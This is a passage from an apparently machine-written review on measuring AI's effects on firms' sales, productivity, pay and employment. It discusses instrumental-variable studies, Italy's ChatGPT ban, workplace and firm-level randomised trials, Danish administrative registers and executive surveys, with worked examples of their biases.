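| Stock-market value | 0.223 | 0.360 |

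For sales, the ordinary estimate of 0.195 means about 22% more over eight years, and the instrumented estimate of 0.317 means about 37% more. The instrument was supposed to remove an upward bias from selection, but the estimates rose. Babina and colleagues suggest that errors in measuring AI staff had shrunk the ordinary estimates, or that firms with poorer prospects had been investing more in AI. The increase could also be due to chance, because the margin of error on 0.317 runs from about 0.02 to 0.61, and the ordinary estimate is well within that range.

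The instrument could also affect growth through channels other than AI. Universities that are strong in AI also produce good statisticians and software engineers, and these graduates may have helped firms with cloud computing or mobile apps, which spread in the same years. Babina and colleagues control for links to universities strong in computer science and to the ten top-ranked universities. They also show that firms with more links to AI-strong universities were not growing faster before 2010. These checks are better than most in this literature, but the second would not detect the effect of a skill that only became valuable after 2010.

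Adding controls for each firm's state lowers the sales estimate from 0.467 to 0.317 and the employment estimate from 0.584 to 0.330, although the sample is almost the same. Much of the link between these universities and growth therefore seems to come from firms being in fast-growing states. State controls don't account for differences in growth within a state, such as those between Boston and rural Massachusetts.

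In 2021 slides from an earlier version of the study, firms that scored one standard deviation higher on the instrument increased their AI-skilled share by 0.439 standard deviations more than other firms. The estimated effect on sales was 0.261, which implies that a one-standard-deviation higher score was associated with about 0.115 more sales growth (0.115 ÷ 0.439 ≈ 0.26). The estimated effect on market value was 0.180 and not statistically significant. The published estimate, after revisions to the data and the extra control for top-ranked universities, is twice as large and significant at the 10% level. Instrumental estimates from fewer than 800 firms can change this much when researchers make reasonable changes to the data or controls.

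The firms that the instrument affected are large companies that hired more AI specialists because they already recruited in the right places. Their gains are a poor guide to what a firm would gain from buying chatbot subscriptions.

### Three instruments for German firms

Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity*, studied 5,851 German firms, of which 409 used AI in 2018. They compare the sales of AI users and other firms with the same staff, capital and purchases, so a higher figure means higher productivity. They use three instruments together:

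- the number of firms in the same industry that had introduced AI
- the firm's past spending on innovation per employee
- whether resistance inside the firm had blocked or delayed innovation

| Estimate | Coefficient, in logarithms | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Level of sales, ordinary regression | 0.055 | 6% higher |
| Level of sales, instruments | 1.179 | more than 3 times as high |
| Level of sales, instruments and reweighting | 0.332 | 39% higher |
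| Growth 2017–18, ordinary regression | 0.012 | 1 point faster |
| Growth 2017–18, instruments | 0.062 | 6 points faster |
| Growth 2017–18, instruments and reweighting | 0.044 | 4 points faster |

The AI of 2018 cannot credibly have tripled a firm's sales without extra staff, capital or materials. Czarnitzki and colleagues call such high coefficients unintuitive and suspect that the instruments do not remove all the differences between firms. They therefore reweight the non-users to match the users in size, inputs and innovation activity. This cuts the estimate by almost three quarters, which suggests that most of the original estimate was bias.

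Past spending on innovation is the easiest instrument to fault. A firm that spends more on new products and machines should sell more, even if none of the money goes on AI. The economists control for continuous research and for buying new technology, but only with yes-or-no variables, which leave out how much a firm spent. According to their figures, a firm that spent €7,000 a year more per employee was about 2.3 percentage points more likely to use AI. If that money raised sales by 1% in ways unrelated to AI, an estimate based on this instrument alone would be too high by 0.01 ÷ 0.023, or 0.43, which is almost eight times the ordinary estimate.

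The number of AI users in an industry has a similar weakness. Industries that took up AI early may have been becoming more productive for other reasons, and the 17 industry groups in the regression are broader than the industries behind the instrument. Spillovers are another problem, since a firm could gain from its suppliers' AI without using any itself.

Czarnitzki and colleagues used internal resistance to innovation as an instrument for AI use because they expected it to discourage adoption. In their data, however, firms that reported resistance were 3.5 percentage points more likely to use AI than similar firms that did not. This is probably because only firms that try to innovate run into opposition to innovation. If so, the variable indicates ambition, which could raise sales even without AI.

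The three instruments pass a standard test of whether different instruments imply the same effect. However, all three may pick out innovative firms in innovative industries. Their estimates would then share the same bias, and the test would not detect it.

The growth estimates are more believable because they remove any fixed advantage that AI users have, but an effect of 6 points is still large. The average AI user's sales grew by only about 5.4% that year, so if the estimate held for all users, their sales would have shrunk slightly on average without AI. The survey also recorded AI use only once. A firm that adopted AI in 2012 is therefore treated as having newly invested in it, although its growth in 2018 may have little to do with adopting AI. The ordinary estimate of about 1 point is safer, but it could also reflect selection.

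### American peers for European firms

Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026), in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, use the European Investment Bank's annual survey, which covers about 12,000 firms in the European Union and 800 in the United States. They match each European firm with American firms in the same sector and size group that are similar in innovation, investment, management and use of outside finance. The instrument for the European firm's AI adoption is the share of its American matches that use AI.

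This design is appealing because American managers do not decide whether to buy AI based on how a Spanish company is doing. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that AI raises labour productivity by 4% on average, with no loss of jobs in the short run, and attribute the productivity gain to more capital per worker. Medium-sized and large firms gain most, and wages are higher at firms that adopt.

The instrument assigns European firms the AI adoption rate of American firms of the same type, but these firms have a lot in common besides their interest in AI. Demand for software may rise on both continents at once, and work that suits AI may also suit cloud computing or remote staff. The matching adds to the problem because it uses traits that also make firms more productive, such as innovation, investment and good management. Unless the regression controls fully for these traits, some of their benefit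 will look like the benefit of AI.

The instrument also contains less information than 12,000 firms would suggest, because all its values come from about 800 American firms. If a European firm has ten American peers, one changed answer moves that firm's instrument value by 10 percentage points. The survey question covers big-data analytics as well as AI.

The 4% figure is plausible because it is close to the 4.8% advantage estimated for French AI users with basic controls, which fell to 2.7% with fuller controls. But the similarity could also mean that the instrument carried over the ordinary differences between firms.

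Instruments can also make AI look harmful. Economists who applied the method to American businesses, many of them small, estimated that AI lowered productivity by roughly 44%. They interpret this as the effect on marginal businesses, whose decision to adopt depended on the instrument, and not on digitally advanced firms that would have adopted anyway. Marginal businesses may well struggle with AI at first, but losing almost half their productivity is hard to believe, as is tripling their sales. Each instrument influenced adoption at different firms, which explains some of the gap between these results, but the instruments' side effects, magnified by the division, probably explain more.

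### Losing access for a month or an hour

Some events change access to AI for everyone in a place at once. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy until 28 April, while users in neighbouring countries kept access. Italian firms had not chosen to lose access, so economists could compare Italians with other Europeans before and after the block.

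*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT. It used hourly records of more than 8,000 professional software developers in Italy and other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. The Italian developers' output fell by around 50% in the first two business days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools for getting around internet blocks.

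The recovery therefore does not show that developers could manage without ChatGPT, because many of them probably had it back. The drop in the first two days is also ambiguous, because it includes time people spent looking for a way round the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a later paper by the same economists, followed more than 36,000 GitHub users. It found that less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones did less routine work. The two sets of results are hard to reconcile, so the ban is weak evidence about how much ChatGPT helped.

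In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues (2023) found that during Italy's month-long ban on ChatGPT, shares in Italian firms more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed ones. Share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors may have feared lasting regulation more than the ban itself. Reading the 9% as lost output would be a mistake, especially as ChatGPT was only four months old when the ban began.

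Service outages are short, but they happen repeatedly and unexpectedly. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, found that trading in US shares falls when ChatGPT is down, which is good evidence that some investors relied on it. A firm's own records could show similar reliance among its staff, for instance if a help desk answered fewer questions during an outage.

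Shocks such as AI outages show how much people depend on AI in their current work, not how much the firm has gained by adopting it. Suppose a clerk who uses AI to write five reports a week loses access on Tuesday. If the clerk postpones that day's report to Wednesday, the daily data show no output on Tuesday, but the weekly data show no effect. If the firm has dismissed the colleague who used to write reports by hand, the outage would appear to cause a large loss of output, although the firm could have coped well if it had never adopted AI. An outage of a few hours also cannot reveal effects on hiring, prices or products, because firms do not change these so quickly.

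Access can also differ because of how a vendor builds its product. When the coding assistant GitHub Copilot launched in 2021, it supported some programming languages and not others. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* (Imas, 2026), a running review of the research, describes a study by Doron Yeverechyahu and colleagues, which found that commits (saved changes to code) rose by 37% to 55% in the supported languages, mainly through small edits and debugging that built on other people's code. Developers did not choose which languages Copilot supported, but the vendor may well have picked languages that were becoming more popular and would have attracted more commits anyway.

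### Trials inside firms

In a randomised trial, the researcher decides by chance who gets AI. Most trials to date have randomised people within firms rather than whole firms.

Zheyuan Cui and colleagues analysed three randomised trials with nearly 5,000 software developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an anonymous Fortune 100 company. According to Imas, developers who used the AI tool completed 26% more pull requests (batches of code submitted for colleagues to check), and less experienced developers gained more. The margin of error on the 26% estimate is wide, from roughly 6% to 46%. The success rate of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) fell by 5.5 percentage points, so some of the extra output may have been trial and error.

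These developers' employers may not have shipped 26% more software, because the extra code has to wait if reviewers are already busy. Such a trial compares two groups of colleagues who share the same managers, reviewers and customers, so it cannot detect anything that affects the whole company equally. Spillovers between the groups also distort the comparison. The gap shrinks if developers with AI help colleagues without it, and widens if they give those colleagues much more code to review.

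In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Eleanor Dillon, Sonia Jaffe and colleagues (2025) came closer to the firm level with a six-month trial of 7,137 office workers at 66 firms. Randomly selected workers in each firm got Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into the programs they already used for email, meetings and documents, and about 80% of them used it. In the second half of the trial, these users spent two fewer hours a week on email and worked less outside normal hours. The economists detected no change in the amount or mix of tasks that people did.

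Every firm in the trial had workers with Copilot and workers without it, so there are no firms without AI to compare them with. The trial shows that the email result holds across many workplaces, but not what happened to any firm's sales or payroll. The design may also explain why people's tasks did not change. One employee with an assistant can clear an inbox faster but cannot cancel the weekly meeting or reassign a colleague's work, whereas a manager who gave everyone the tool could do both.

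A company can also randomise its customers. Lu Fang and colleagues ran seven experiments in online retail in 2023 and 2024, which Imas also reviews. An AI chatbot for customer service raised sales by 16%, while AI-written product descriptions raised them by about 2%. Sales are a firm-level outcome, unlike pull requests, and customers do not choose which version of the shop they see. But each figure covers only one use of AI, and shoppers might otherwise have made some of the extra purchases later or elsewhere on the site.

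### Trials that randomise whole firms

In a very small business, the person and the firm are nearly the same thing. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2023) ran a five-month experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya and measured their firms' revenue and profit. Some owners got an AI business adviser, built on OpenAI's GPT-4, through WhatsApp, and the others got a standard business guide.

On average the adviser had no statistically significant effect. But businesses that had been doing well before the trial improved by roughly 15%, and those that had been doing badly got 8% to 10% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average effect would be a gain of about 3%, which is too small to detect among 640 businesses with volatile sales.

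If stronger firms are also more likely to adopt AI, a policy that pushed struggling shops to adopt it could lower their profits, even if every study of voluntary adopters had found a benefit. However, the trial tested AI advice. A shop owner who asked a chatbot how to raise sales had to judge the answer, and weaker owners may have judged it less well. An AI tool that kept their accounts might have helped them more.

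Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning (2026) randomised 515 fast-growing start-ups in *Mapping AI into Production*. They taught the treated firms how other companies had reorganised their work around AI, without withholding AI from any firm. The treated firms found 44% more uses for AI than the comparison firms, completed 12% more tasks and were 18% more likely to win paying customers. Their revenue was 1.9 times as high. They asked for about 40% less outside capital and did not want more staff.

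This is the strongest evidence so far that AI can change the results of a whole company, because firms were randomly assigned to the training. It does not measure the effect of adopting AI, since the comparison firms could use AI too. One also cannot divide the rise in revenue by the rise in AI uses to get the value of each use, because the case studies may also have taught founders something about strategy. That would be a direct effect, like the consultant's advice in the lottery example. The revenue result calls for the most caution because start-up revenue is very uneven, and a few big successes can double a group's average.

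| Trial | What chance decided | Size | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large companies | which developers got a coding tool | nearly 5,000 developers | 26% more pull requests among users |
| Microsoft Copilot | which workers got an assistant | 7,137 workers in 66 firms | two fewer hours of email a week among users |
| Kenyan small businesses | which owners got an AI adviser | 640 businesses | no significant average effect |
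| Start-ups | which firms learned how others use AI | 515 firms | revenue 1.9 times as high |

### Volunteers and people who ignore the tool

Randomisation removes selection bias between the two groups in a trial, but firms usually choose whether to take part. The 66 firms in the Copilot study were willing to buy or test a new Microsoft product, and start-ups that sign up for AI training presumably expect to profit from it. The results are valid for firms like these, but the samples would not include an insurer that forbids its staff to use chatbots, for example.

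Selection bias also returns when some people offered the tool don't use it. Suppose a firm offers AI to 100 of its 200 developers, chosen at random, and only the 60 quicker ones use it. Each of them would have finished 10 tasks a month without AI and finishes 12 with it, while each of the other 40 finishes 7. Comparing users with non-users gives a difference of five tasks a month, although AI adds only two.

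| Comparison | Tasks per month | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Users and those who ignored the offer | 12 and 7 | 5 |
| Users and everyone without an offer | 12 and 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Everyone with an offer and everyone without | 10 and 8.8 | 1.2 |

Only the last comparison is between randomly assigned groups. Its difference of 1.2 tasks is the effect of offering the tool, and dividing that by the 60% who used it gives the effect of using it, which is 2 tasks. This method uses the offer as an instrument, and it is how Cui and colleagues get their 26% estimate. Companies that report how much better their enthusiastic users perform are usually making the first or second comparison.

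Dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in AI use becomes less reliable as AI spreads, because people who aren't offered a tool find their own. If 80% of the group offered a tool use AI, and so do 50% of the other group, the gap in use is only 30 points. The division then multiplies any side effect of the trial, such as the effect of training that came with the tool, by more than three. The estimate also applies only to people who use AI if a researcher provides it and not otherwise. By 2026 these people are a reluctant minority in many office jobs, and their gains may be quite different from those of colleagues who started on their own.

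### Developers who will not work without AI

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had the opposite problem of finding people willing to work without AI. Its first trial, in early 2025, involved 16 experienced programmers working on large open-source projects they knew well. They listed 246 real tasks of about two hours each, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Randomising by task lets each programmer serve as their own comparison, so a small number of people can yield a usable result.

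The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The slowdown is out of date, because the coding tools of early 2025 were far weaker than today's. The gap between belief and measurement will stay relevant for longer to anyone who relies on surveys, because these were experts judging their own work.

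METR began a second round in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026) reports that the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The new ones took 4% less, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the real gains were probably larger.

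Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so programmers gave up less money by refusing. Those who did take part could choose which tasks to submit, and between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. These are likely the tasks where AI helps most.

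The effect on the estimate can be large. Suppose a programmer has ten equally long tasks, and AI cuts the time for five of them by 60% and for the other five by 10%, an average saving of 35%. If the programmer submits only the second five, the estimate will be 10%, even if METR randomises them correctly. The bias also grows as the tools improve, because people become less willing to risk working without them. A trial could therefore show a steady or even falling benefit while the true benefit rises.

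Measuring how many hours a task took had also become harder, because programmers increasingly gave a task to an AI agent and did something else while it ran, sometimes with several agents at once.

A trial that randomised whole firms would face the same reluctance on a larger scale. A software company that writes most of its code with AI is unlikely to give it up for a year for research, however much it is paid. The companies that agreed would mostly be those that would lose little by giving up AI, and a comparison group drawn from them would make AI look less useful than it is.

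## What administrative records and executives' reports say about outcomes

Most trials inside firms measure output on specific tasks, such as emails answered or code submitted. To study AI's effects on jobs, wages and sales, researchers use records that firms file with governments or ask executives what AI has changed. Both sources have mostly shown small effects so far, although each could miss larger ones.

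### What registers contain and what linking loses

Payroll registers list who works for whom and for how much. Tax records contain firms' revenue and costs, and business registers track when firms open and close. Denmark's records are among the most complete. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses a payroll register that has listed every job in the country since 2008, with its monthly earnings, hours, occupation and industry. Pulito and colleagues also use firm registers, which include each company's revenue, capital, exports and value added (revenue minus the goods and services it buys from others). Statistics Denmark can join these records to survey answers because every person and company has an official number.

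Registers also cover firms that don't answer a survey. In Pulito and colleagues' survey, 23.1% of firms replied in 2023 and 18.9% in 2024. Respondents had 90 employees on average, against 36 among all eligible firms. Pulito and colleagues used the registers to estimate each firm's chance of replying and weighted the answers so that a respondent with a 10% chance counts as ten firms. The weights brought the average down to 38 employees but, like the Census Bureau's, cannot correct for managers who replied because they were interested in AI.

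Administrative records can contain errors even when employers report accurately. According to *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015), mismatches and time lapses can arise when an agency compiles a person's history, and smaller jobs may be missing. The German register used in *High-skilled Human Workers in Non-Routine Jobs are Susceptible to AI Automation* (2024) excludes civil servants and the self-employed. It also caps recorded pay at the limit for social security contributions, so researchers estimate pay above the cap. If AI raised the salaries of engineers who already earned more than the cap, their recorded pay would not change.

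Researchers lose few firms in linking adoption data to administrative records when the statistical office draws the survey sample from the register. Humlum and Vestergaard lost 445 of 25,241 complete answers at this step. Researchers lose more firms when the adoption data come from a vendor's customer list or from job adverts, because they then have to match company names. A café that trades as "Blue Door" and pays tax as "J. Patel Holdings" may go unmatched, and this is probably most common among small firms.

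Studies that leave out firms that close can overstate employment growth. Suppose 100 firms of equal size adopt AI, and 90 increase employment by 4% while 10 close. A study of the survivors would find growth of 4%, but employment across all 100 firms fell by 6.4% (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 100). Researchers can use a business register to count the closures, but only if they recorded each firm's use of AI before it closed.

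Administrative records are also harder to use when a firm is part of a group of companies. A hotel group may employ all its staff through one subsidiary and take all its bookings through another, and the registers list the two as separate companies. If the AI survey goes to the booking company, the study has an adopter with no employees. Other groups file a single set of accounts, so the records don't show each subsidiary's sales. Researchers can add the subsidiaries together, but the whole group then counts as an adopter even if only one subsidiary uses AI.

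Company accounts also arrive late. Humlum and Vestergaard had payroll records up to December 2024 but accounts only up to 2022, so they could study pay and jobs but not sales or productivity.

### Danish workers and their employers

In late 2024 Humlum and Vestergaard invited 115,000 Danish workers to a survey through the digital mailbox that every resident has. They picked workplaces at random and invited staff there in 11 occupations in which chatbots could save time, including accountants, software developers, office clerks and teachers. They obtained 24,796 complete responses linked to the registers, from 21.6% of those invited, across about 7,000 workplaces.

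The researchers randomly varied the prize for taking part in the survey to test whether respondents were unusual. Raising the prize from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner increased the response rate from 20% to 23%. If people willing to respond for the smaller prize were more likely to use AI, the larger prize should have brought in a greater share of non-users, but chatbot use differed by at most 2 percentage points between the prize groups. The Census Bureau has no such check on businesses that do not answer its survey.

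The study has two definitions of adoption. A worker is an adopter after using a chatbot for work at least once, and a workplace is an adopter if its staff say the employer encourages chatbot use. About 43% of workers had such an employer.

Chatbot users whose employers encouraged the tools earned about 9% more than similar non-users whose employers did not, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more. Both gaps existed before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare the changes since then. Their estimates were close to zero. The table gives the effects that lie outside their 95% confidence intervals.

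| Outcome | Comparison | Effects ruled out |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings, yearly estimate | chatbot users and non-users | more than 2% |
| Earnings, single months | chatbot users and non-users | more than 3% |
| Total hours | workplaces with and without encouragement | more than 2% |
| Share of staff aged 22 to 25 | workplaces with and without encouragement | more than a third of a percentage point |
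| Monthly hiring and departures | workplaces with and without encouragement | more than 0.5% of employment |

The earnings result also holds for daily chatbot users and for people who reported saving more than an hour a day. Users' pay was already rising slightly faster than non-users' before ChatGPT. The yearly estimates subtract that difference in trend, which assumes it would have continued.

The result for young workers is the most informative. Their share of employment in the exposed Danish occupations was about 8% and fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. If their share had fallen by 0.33 points, the most the data allow, at every workplace that encouraged chatbot use, those workplaces would account for 0.43 × 0.33, or about 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline. A fall of 0.33 points from 8% is a relative fall of about 4%, half the 8%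 fall that Hosseini and Lichtinger found for junior staff at American firms that advertised for AI integrators. Both results could be right, because hiring an integrator is a much bigger step than encouraging chatbot use.

### How much a 2% bound rules out

A precise estimate of no effect on pay does not rule out an effect on productivity. Chatbot users in the Danish survey reported saving about 3% of their working hours on average. If they were actually 3% more productive and their employers passed on a third of the gain, their earnings would have risen by 1%, which the study could not distinguish from zero. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, ruled out effects above 1%, but the bound has since doubled to 2%.

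The bound on hours is also looser than it looks, because about 41% of workers had used a chatbot for work even where employers offered no encouragement, training or company chatbot. Encouraged workers were about 36 percentage points more likely than others to have used one. If encouragement affects hours only by getting more staff to use chatbots, a 2% effect from encouragement would imply an effect of about 5.5% (2 ÷ 0.36) from moving a whole workforce from no use to use.

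The sample may also miss the largest job losses. Humlum and Vestergaard invited people who worked in the 11 occupations in June 2024, so a company that had closed its call centre the year before would have had no call-centre staff left to invite. They partly address this by following everyone who worked at the surveyed workplaces before ChatGPT's release, including those who later left. These people's hours did not change relative to those of similar workers elsewhere. But this check cannot cover workplaces outside the survey.

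Chatbot users changed occupation more often than non-users. Between November 2022 and December 2024, their hours in their latest occupation rose by about 4% of a full-time job more than non-users' hours did. The earnings of users who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that chatbots help people into new work, but they acknowledge that newcomers to a job may find a chatbot more useful. The register's occupation codes are also not very reliable. They matched the survey for 87% of respondents overall but only 69% of marketing professionals, and employers often fail to update them when someone changes role.

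The study is therefore strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not quickly change pay or working hours at the firms that encouraged them. It provides much less evidence about output, or about the AI agents of 2026, which can do far more of a job unaided.

### Sales per worker and headcount

Even when the accounts are available, they contain sales, which are price times quantity. They rarely contain productivity in the economist's sense of output per unit of work. Suppose a translation agency with 10 staff translates 1,000 documents a year at €1,000 each, for sales of €100,000 per worker. With AI the same staff translate 1,500 documents, but rivals have AI too and the price falls to €700. Sales per worker rise to €105,000. A study using sales per worker would measure a gain of 5%, although each worker produces 50% more. Another agency could show the same 5% gain by raising its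 prices without translating any more documents.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, face this problem in a survey of American finance chiefs. They calculate that about 15% of the growth in revenue per worker comes from extra capital. The rest could be real efficiency gains, but they point out that it could also include higher markups or changes in what firms buy from suppliers.

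Purchases from suppliers matter because sales per worker counts only a firm's own employees. For example, a firm with 100 employees and sales of €10 million might let 20 people go and pay a contractor €1 million to do their work.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 100 | 80 | −20% |
| Sales per worker | €100,000 | €125,000 | +25% |
| Value added per worker, if the firm buys nothing else | €100,000 | €112,500 | +12.5% |

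The same people may be doing the same work at the same speed, but if the firm bought AI that year, a study would find that AI had cut jobs by a fifth and made the remaining staff much more productive. Using value added removes half of the false gain, because it deducts the contractor's bill. Paying for AI affects the figures much as paying a contractor does. Subscriptions, services and training make up about 65% of AI spending at the smaller firms in the finance chiefs' survey and 54% at the larger ones, and sales per worker deducts none of this spending. The error can also hide a loss of work. The firms in Stevens's study that replaced online freelancers with AI would show no fall in headcount, because the freelancers were never on the payroll.

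Online profiles give a different headcount from payrolls. Suppose a company has 60 office staff, all with profiles, and 40 warehouse staff without them. If it hires six people for the office and cuts six from the warehouse, its payroll stays at 100, but its profile count rises by 10%. A data company can adjust for occupations that rarely have profiles, but the adjustment is an estimate. People are also slow to update their profiles after losing a job, and a contractor may list the client as an employer. These errors may partly explain why heavy AI spenders among Ramp's customers appeared to grow by 10% while Danish payrolls showed no effect, though the larger reason is probably that fast-growing American start-ups differ from Danish workplaces.

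### Asking executives what AI changed

A survey can ask executives directly how much difference AI made, without using a comparison group. In the survey that Yotzov and colleagues ran between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% of executives reported no effect on productivity, defined as sales per employee, and more than 90% reported no effect on their firm's employment over the previous three years.

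The Census Bureau asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8% reported an increase and 2.6% a decrease, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). Two years later, 2.3% reported an increase, 2.0% a decrease and 95.7% no change. Weighting the answers by employment gives essentially the same result. These shares almost certainly refer to firms that use AI, not to all firms. In the first round, 5.4% of respondents reported a change when only about 5% of firms used AI, so if the shares covered all firms, every user would have had to report a change.

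The answers record only the direction of the change, so the increases and decreases may not cancel out. The six-month window also excludes any jobs a firm cut because of AI a year earlier. Still, 64% of adopters said they had changed nothing about the business to use AI, so large effects on jobs are unlikely at most of them.

Baslandze and colleagues surveyed 734 finance chiefs and other senior financial executives around the end of 2025. In an earlier version of the paper, the median firm had 118 employees. The executives reported that AI had almost no effect on total employment in 2025. For 2026, those at firms with 500 or more workers expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7%, and those at smaller firms expected a slight increase. Weighted to represent the economy, the forecasts imply about 500,000 fewer jobs, or less than 0.4% of the workforce, with a range of about 260,000 to 740,000.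 That range accounts for sampling error but not for errors in the executives' forecasts.

### When an executive knows the counterfactual

Executives' answers about AI's effect on their own firms avoid some of the confounding in other designs. In the earlier example of the newly funded start-up, the finance chief knows that the investors' money paid for the hiring and can leave that hiring out of the answer. In potential-outcomes notation, the executive estimates Y(1) − Y(0) directly, so researchers don't need another firm to stand in for Y(0).

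But the executive has not observed Y(0) either. Y(0) is sometimes easy to guess, for instance when a chatbot takes over the work of five call handlers and the firm dismisses them. It is much harder to guess if sales rise by 6% in a year when the firm introduces AI-written advertising, a competitor closes and the economy picks up. It is just as hard to account for hiring that never happened. A firm that planned to recruit ten people but recruits seven because of AI has three fewer jobs than it would have had, but its payroll has still grown, and its manager may well answer "no change".

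Baslandze and colleagues found a sign of this difficulty by measuring productivity in two ways. They asked executives how AI had changed output per worker, and they also calculated the change from two other answers:

implied productivity growth = revenue growth due to AI − employment growth due to AI

| Average effect of AI on productivity | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| As executives report it | 1.8% | 3.0% |
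| Implied by revenue and employment | 0.6% | 1.8% |

The economists think that efficiency improves before revenue does, and they note that the gains executives reported for 2025 match the implied gains expected for 2026. This is plausible, but the 2026 figure is a forecast by the same executives. They may also overrate AI's effect on efficiency, as the programmers in METR's first trial did.

Rounding could also explain some of the gap. Executives chose from ranges, and the economists counted "1 to 5%" as 3% and "little to no change" as zero. If AI raised a firm's revenue by 0.8% and its output per worker by 1.2%, its executive could truthfully choose "little to no change" for revenue and "1 to 5%" for output per worker, and the economists would count these as 0% and 3%.

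Executives' forecasts also differ between surveys. American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expected AI to raise productivity by 2.25% over three years, or about 0.75% a year, while the finance chiefs' answers, collected in the same few months, imply a rise of 1.8% in 2026 alone. Executives and employees disagree about whether AI will raise or lower employment. Executives in the four countries expected it to cut employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, whereas American employees expected a rise of 0.5%.

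Baslandze and colleagues defend their respondents' judgement by showing that the firms' past forecasts of sales, prices and wages came close to what they later recorded. This is good evidence that finance chiefs know their own businesses, but it does not show that they can tell how much of their sales growth came from AI, and there are no accounts to check those estimates against.

### Sales that adopters take from rivals

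Executives' reports about AI also omit its effects on other firms. The executive of a shop that loses customers to a competitor with better AI-written advertising will correctly report that the shop's own use of AI had no effect. Comparisons between firms have the opposite problem, because they count the shop's loss as part of its competitor's gain.

Suppose two furniture shops each sell €10 million a year. Shop A starts using AI to target its advertising and gains €1 million of sales, €0.8 million from shop B's customers and €0.2 million from people who would not otherwise have bought furniture.

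| Sales | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop A, with AI | €10.0m | €11.0m | +€1.0m |
| Shop B, without AI | €10.0m | €9.2m | −€0.8m |
| Both shops | €20.0m | €20.2m | +€0.2m |

Difference-in-differences subtracts B's change from A's and gives €1.8 million, or 18% of A's original sales. The true effect on A is 10%, and sales at the two shops together rose by only 1%. In general:

estimated effect = effect on adopters − effect of their adoption on the comparison firms

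An economist who applied the 18% estimate to both shops would predict €3.6 million of extra sales if both adopted. But if B bought the same tool and won its customers back, the real gain might be nearer €0.4 million. Using a comparison shop in another city would correct the estimate for A but would not show the loss at B. Measuring the total effect requires comparing whole markets in which different shares of firms adopt. The study would instead understate the effect on A if A's growth brought more orders to a comparison firm that supplied its timber.

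In *Competing with Robots* (2020), Daron Acemoglu, Claire Lelarge and Pascual Restrepo studied how industrial robots affected both individual firms and whole markets. Only 598 of the 55,390 French manufacturers in their data bought robots between 2010 and 2015, but those firms employed a fifth of the workers. The robot buyers became more productive and added staff, so a comparison of firms would suggest that robots create jobs. However, a firm's employment fell by about 2.5% for every 10-percentage-point rise in robot adoption among its competitors. In industries where adoption rose by 20 percentage points, total employment fell by about 3.2%. The market-level result therefore has the opposite sign from the firm-level one, though it may also reflect selection, because declining industries may have had more reason to automate.

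No study of AI has yet measured rivals' losses as directly, but some evidence suggests that they could matter. In Babina and colleagues' data, the growth linked to AI went mainly to larger firms. Castellacci also reviews a study of China from 2010 to 2020 by Lu, Phillips and Yang, which found that AI raised industry concentration (the share of business held by the largest firms) while cloud computing lowered it. Among the finance chiefs' firms, those that invested in AI mainly to reach or serve customers had implied productivity growth about 0.8 points higher in 2025 than similar firms without that motive. Some of those customers must have come from other firms, but the survey does not show how many.

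Humlum and Vestergaard argue that AI adoption had negligible effects on other firms in Denmark. In their economic model, adopters can affect other firms only if adopters' own pay or employment changes, and neither did. But the model estimates productivity from pay. If chatbots made workers more productive without raising their wages, as the reported time savings suggest, employers could have won business from rivals, and the model would not capture this. More convincing evidence is that the 11 exposed occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, which leaves little room for large losses at firms without AI.

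The evidence on young workers is harder to interpret. *You're (not) Hired* uses American records that match employers to employees and compares combinations of industry and state. In the 20% most exposed to AI, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by 12% in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because firms hired fewer of them. Because the study compares whole markets, its estimate includes jobs lost at rivals of firms that adopted AI, but also the effects of anything else that hit exposed industries at the time. In Denmark, early-career employment also fell in several exposed occupations, by about as much at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use as at those that did not. Humlum and Vestergaard conclude that adoption did not drive the decline, and suggest that the state of the economy or hiring freezes in anticipation of AI may explain it. Such freezes would still be an effect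 of AI, but a comparison of adopters with other firms would miss them if both groups froze hiring.

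## Short study periods and small samples

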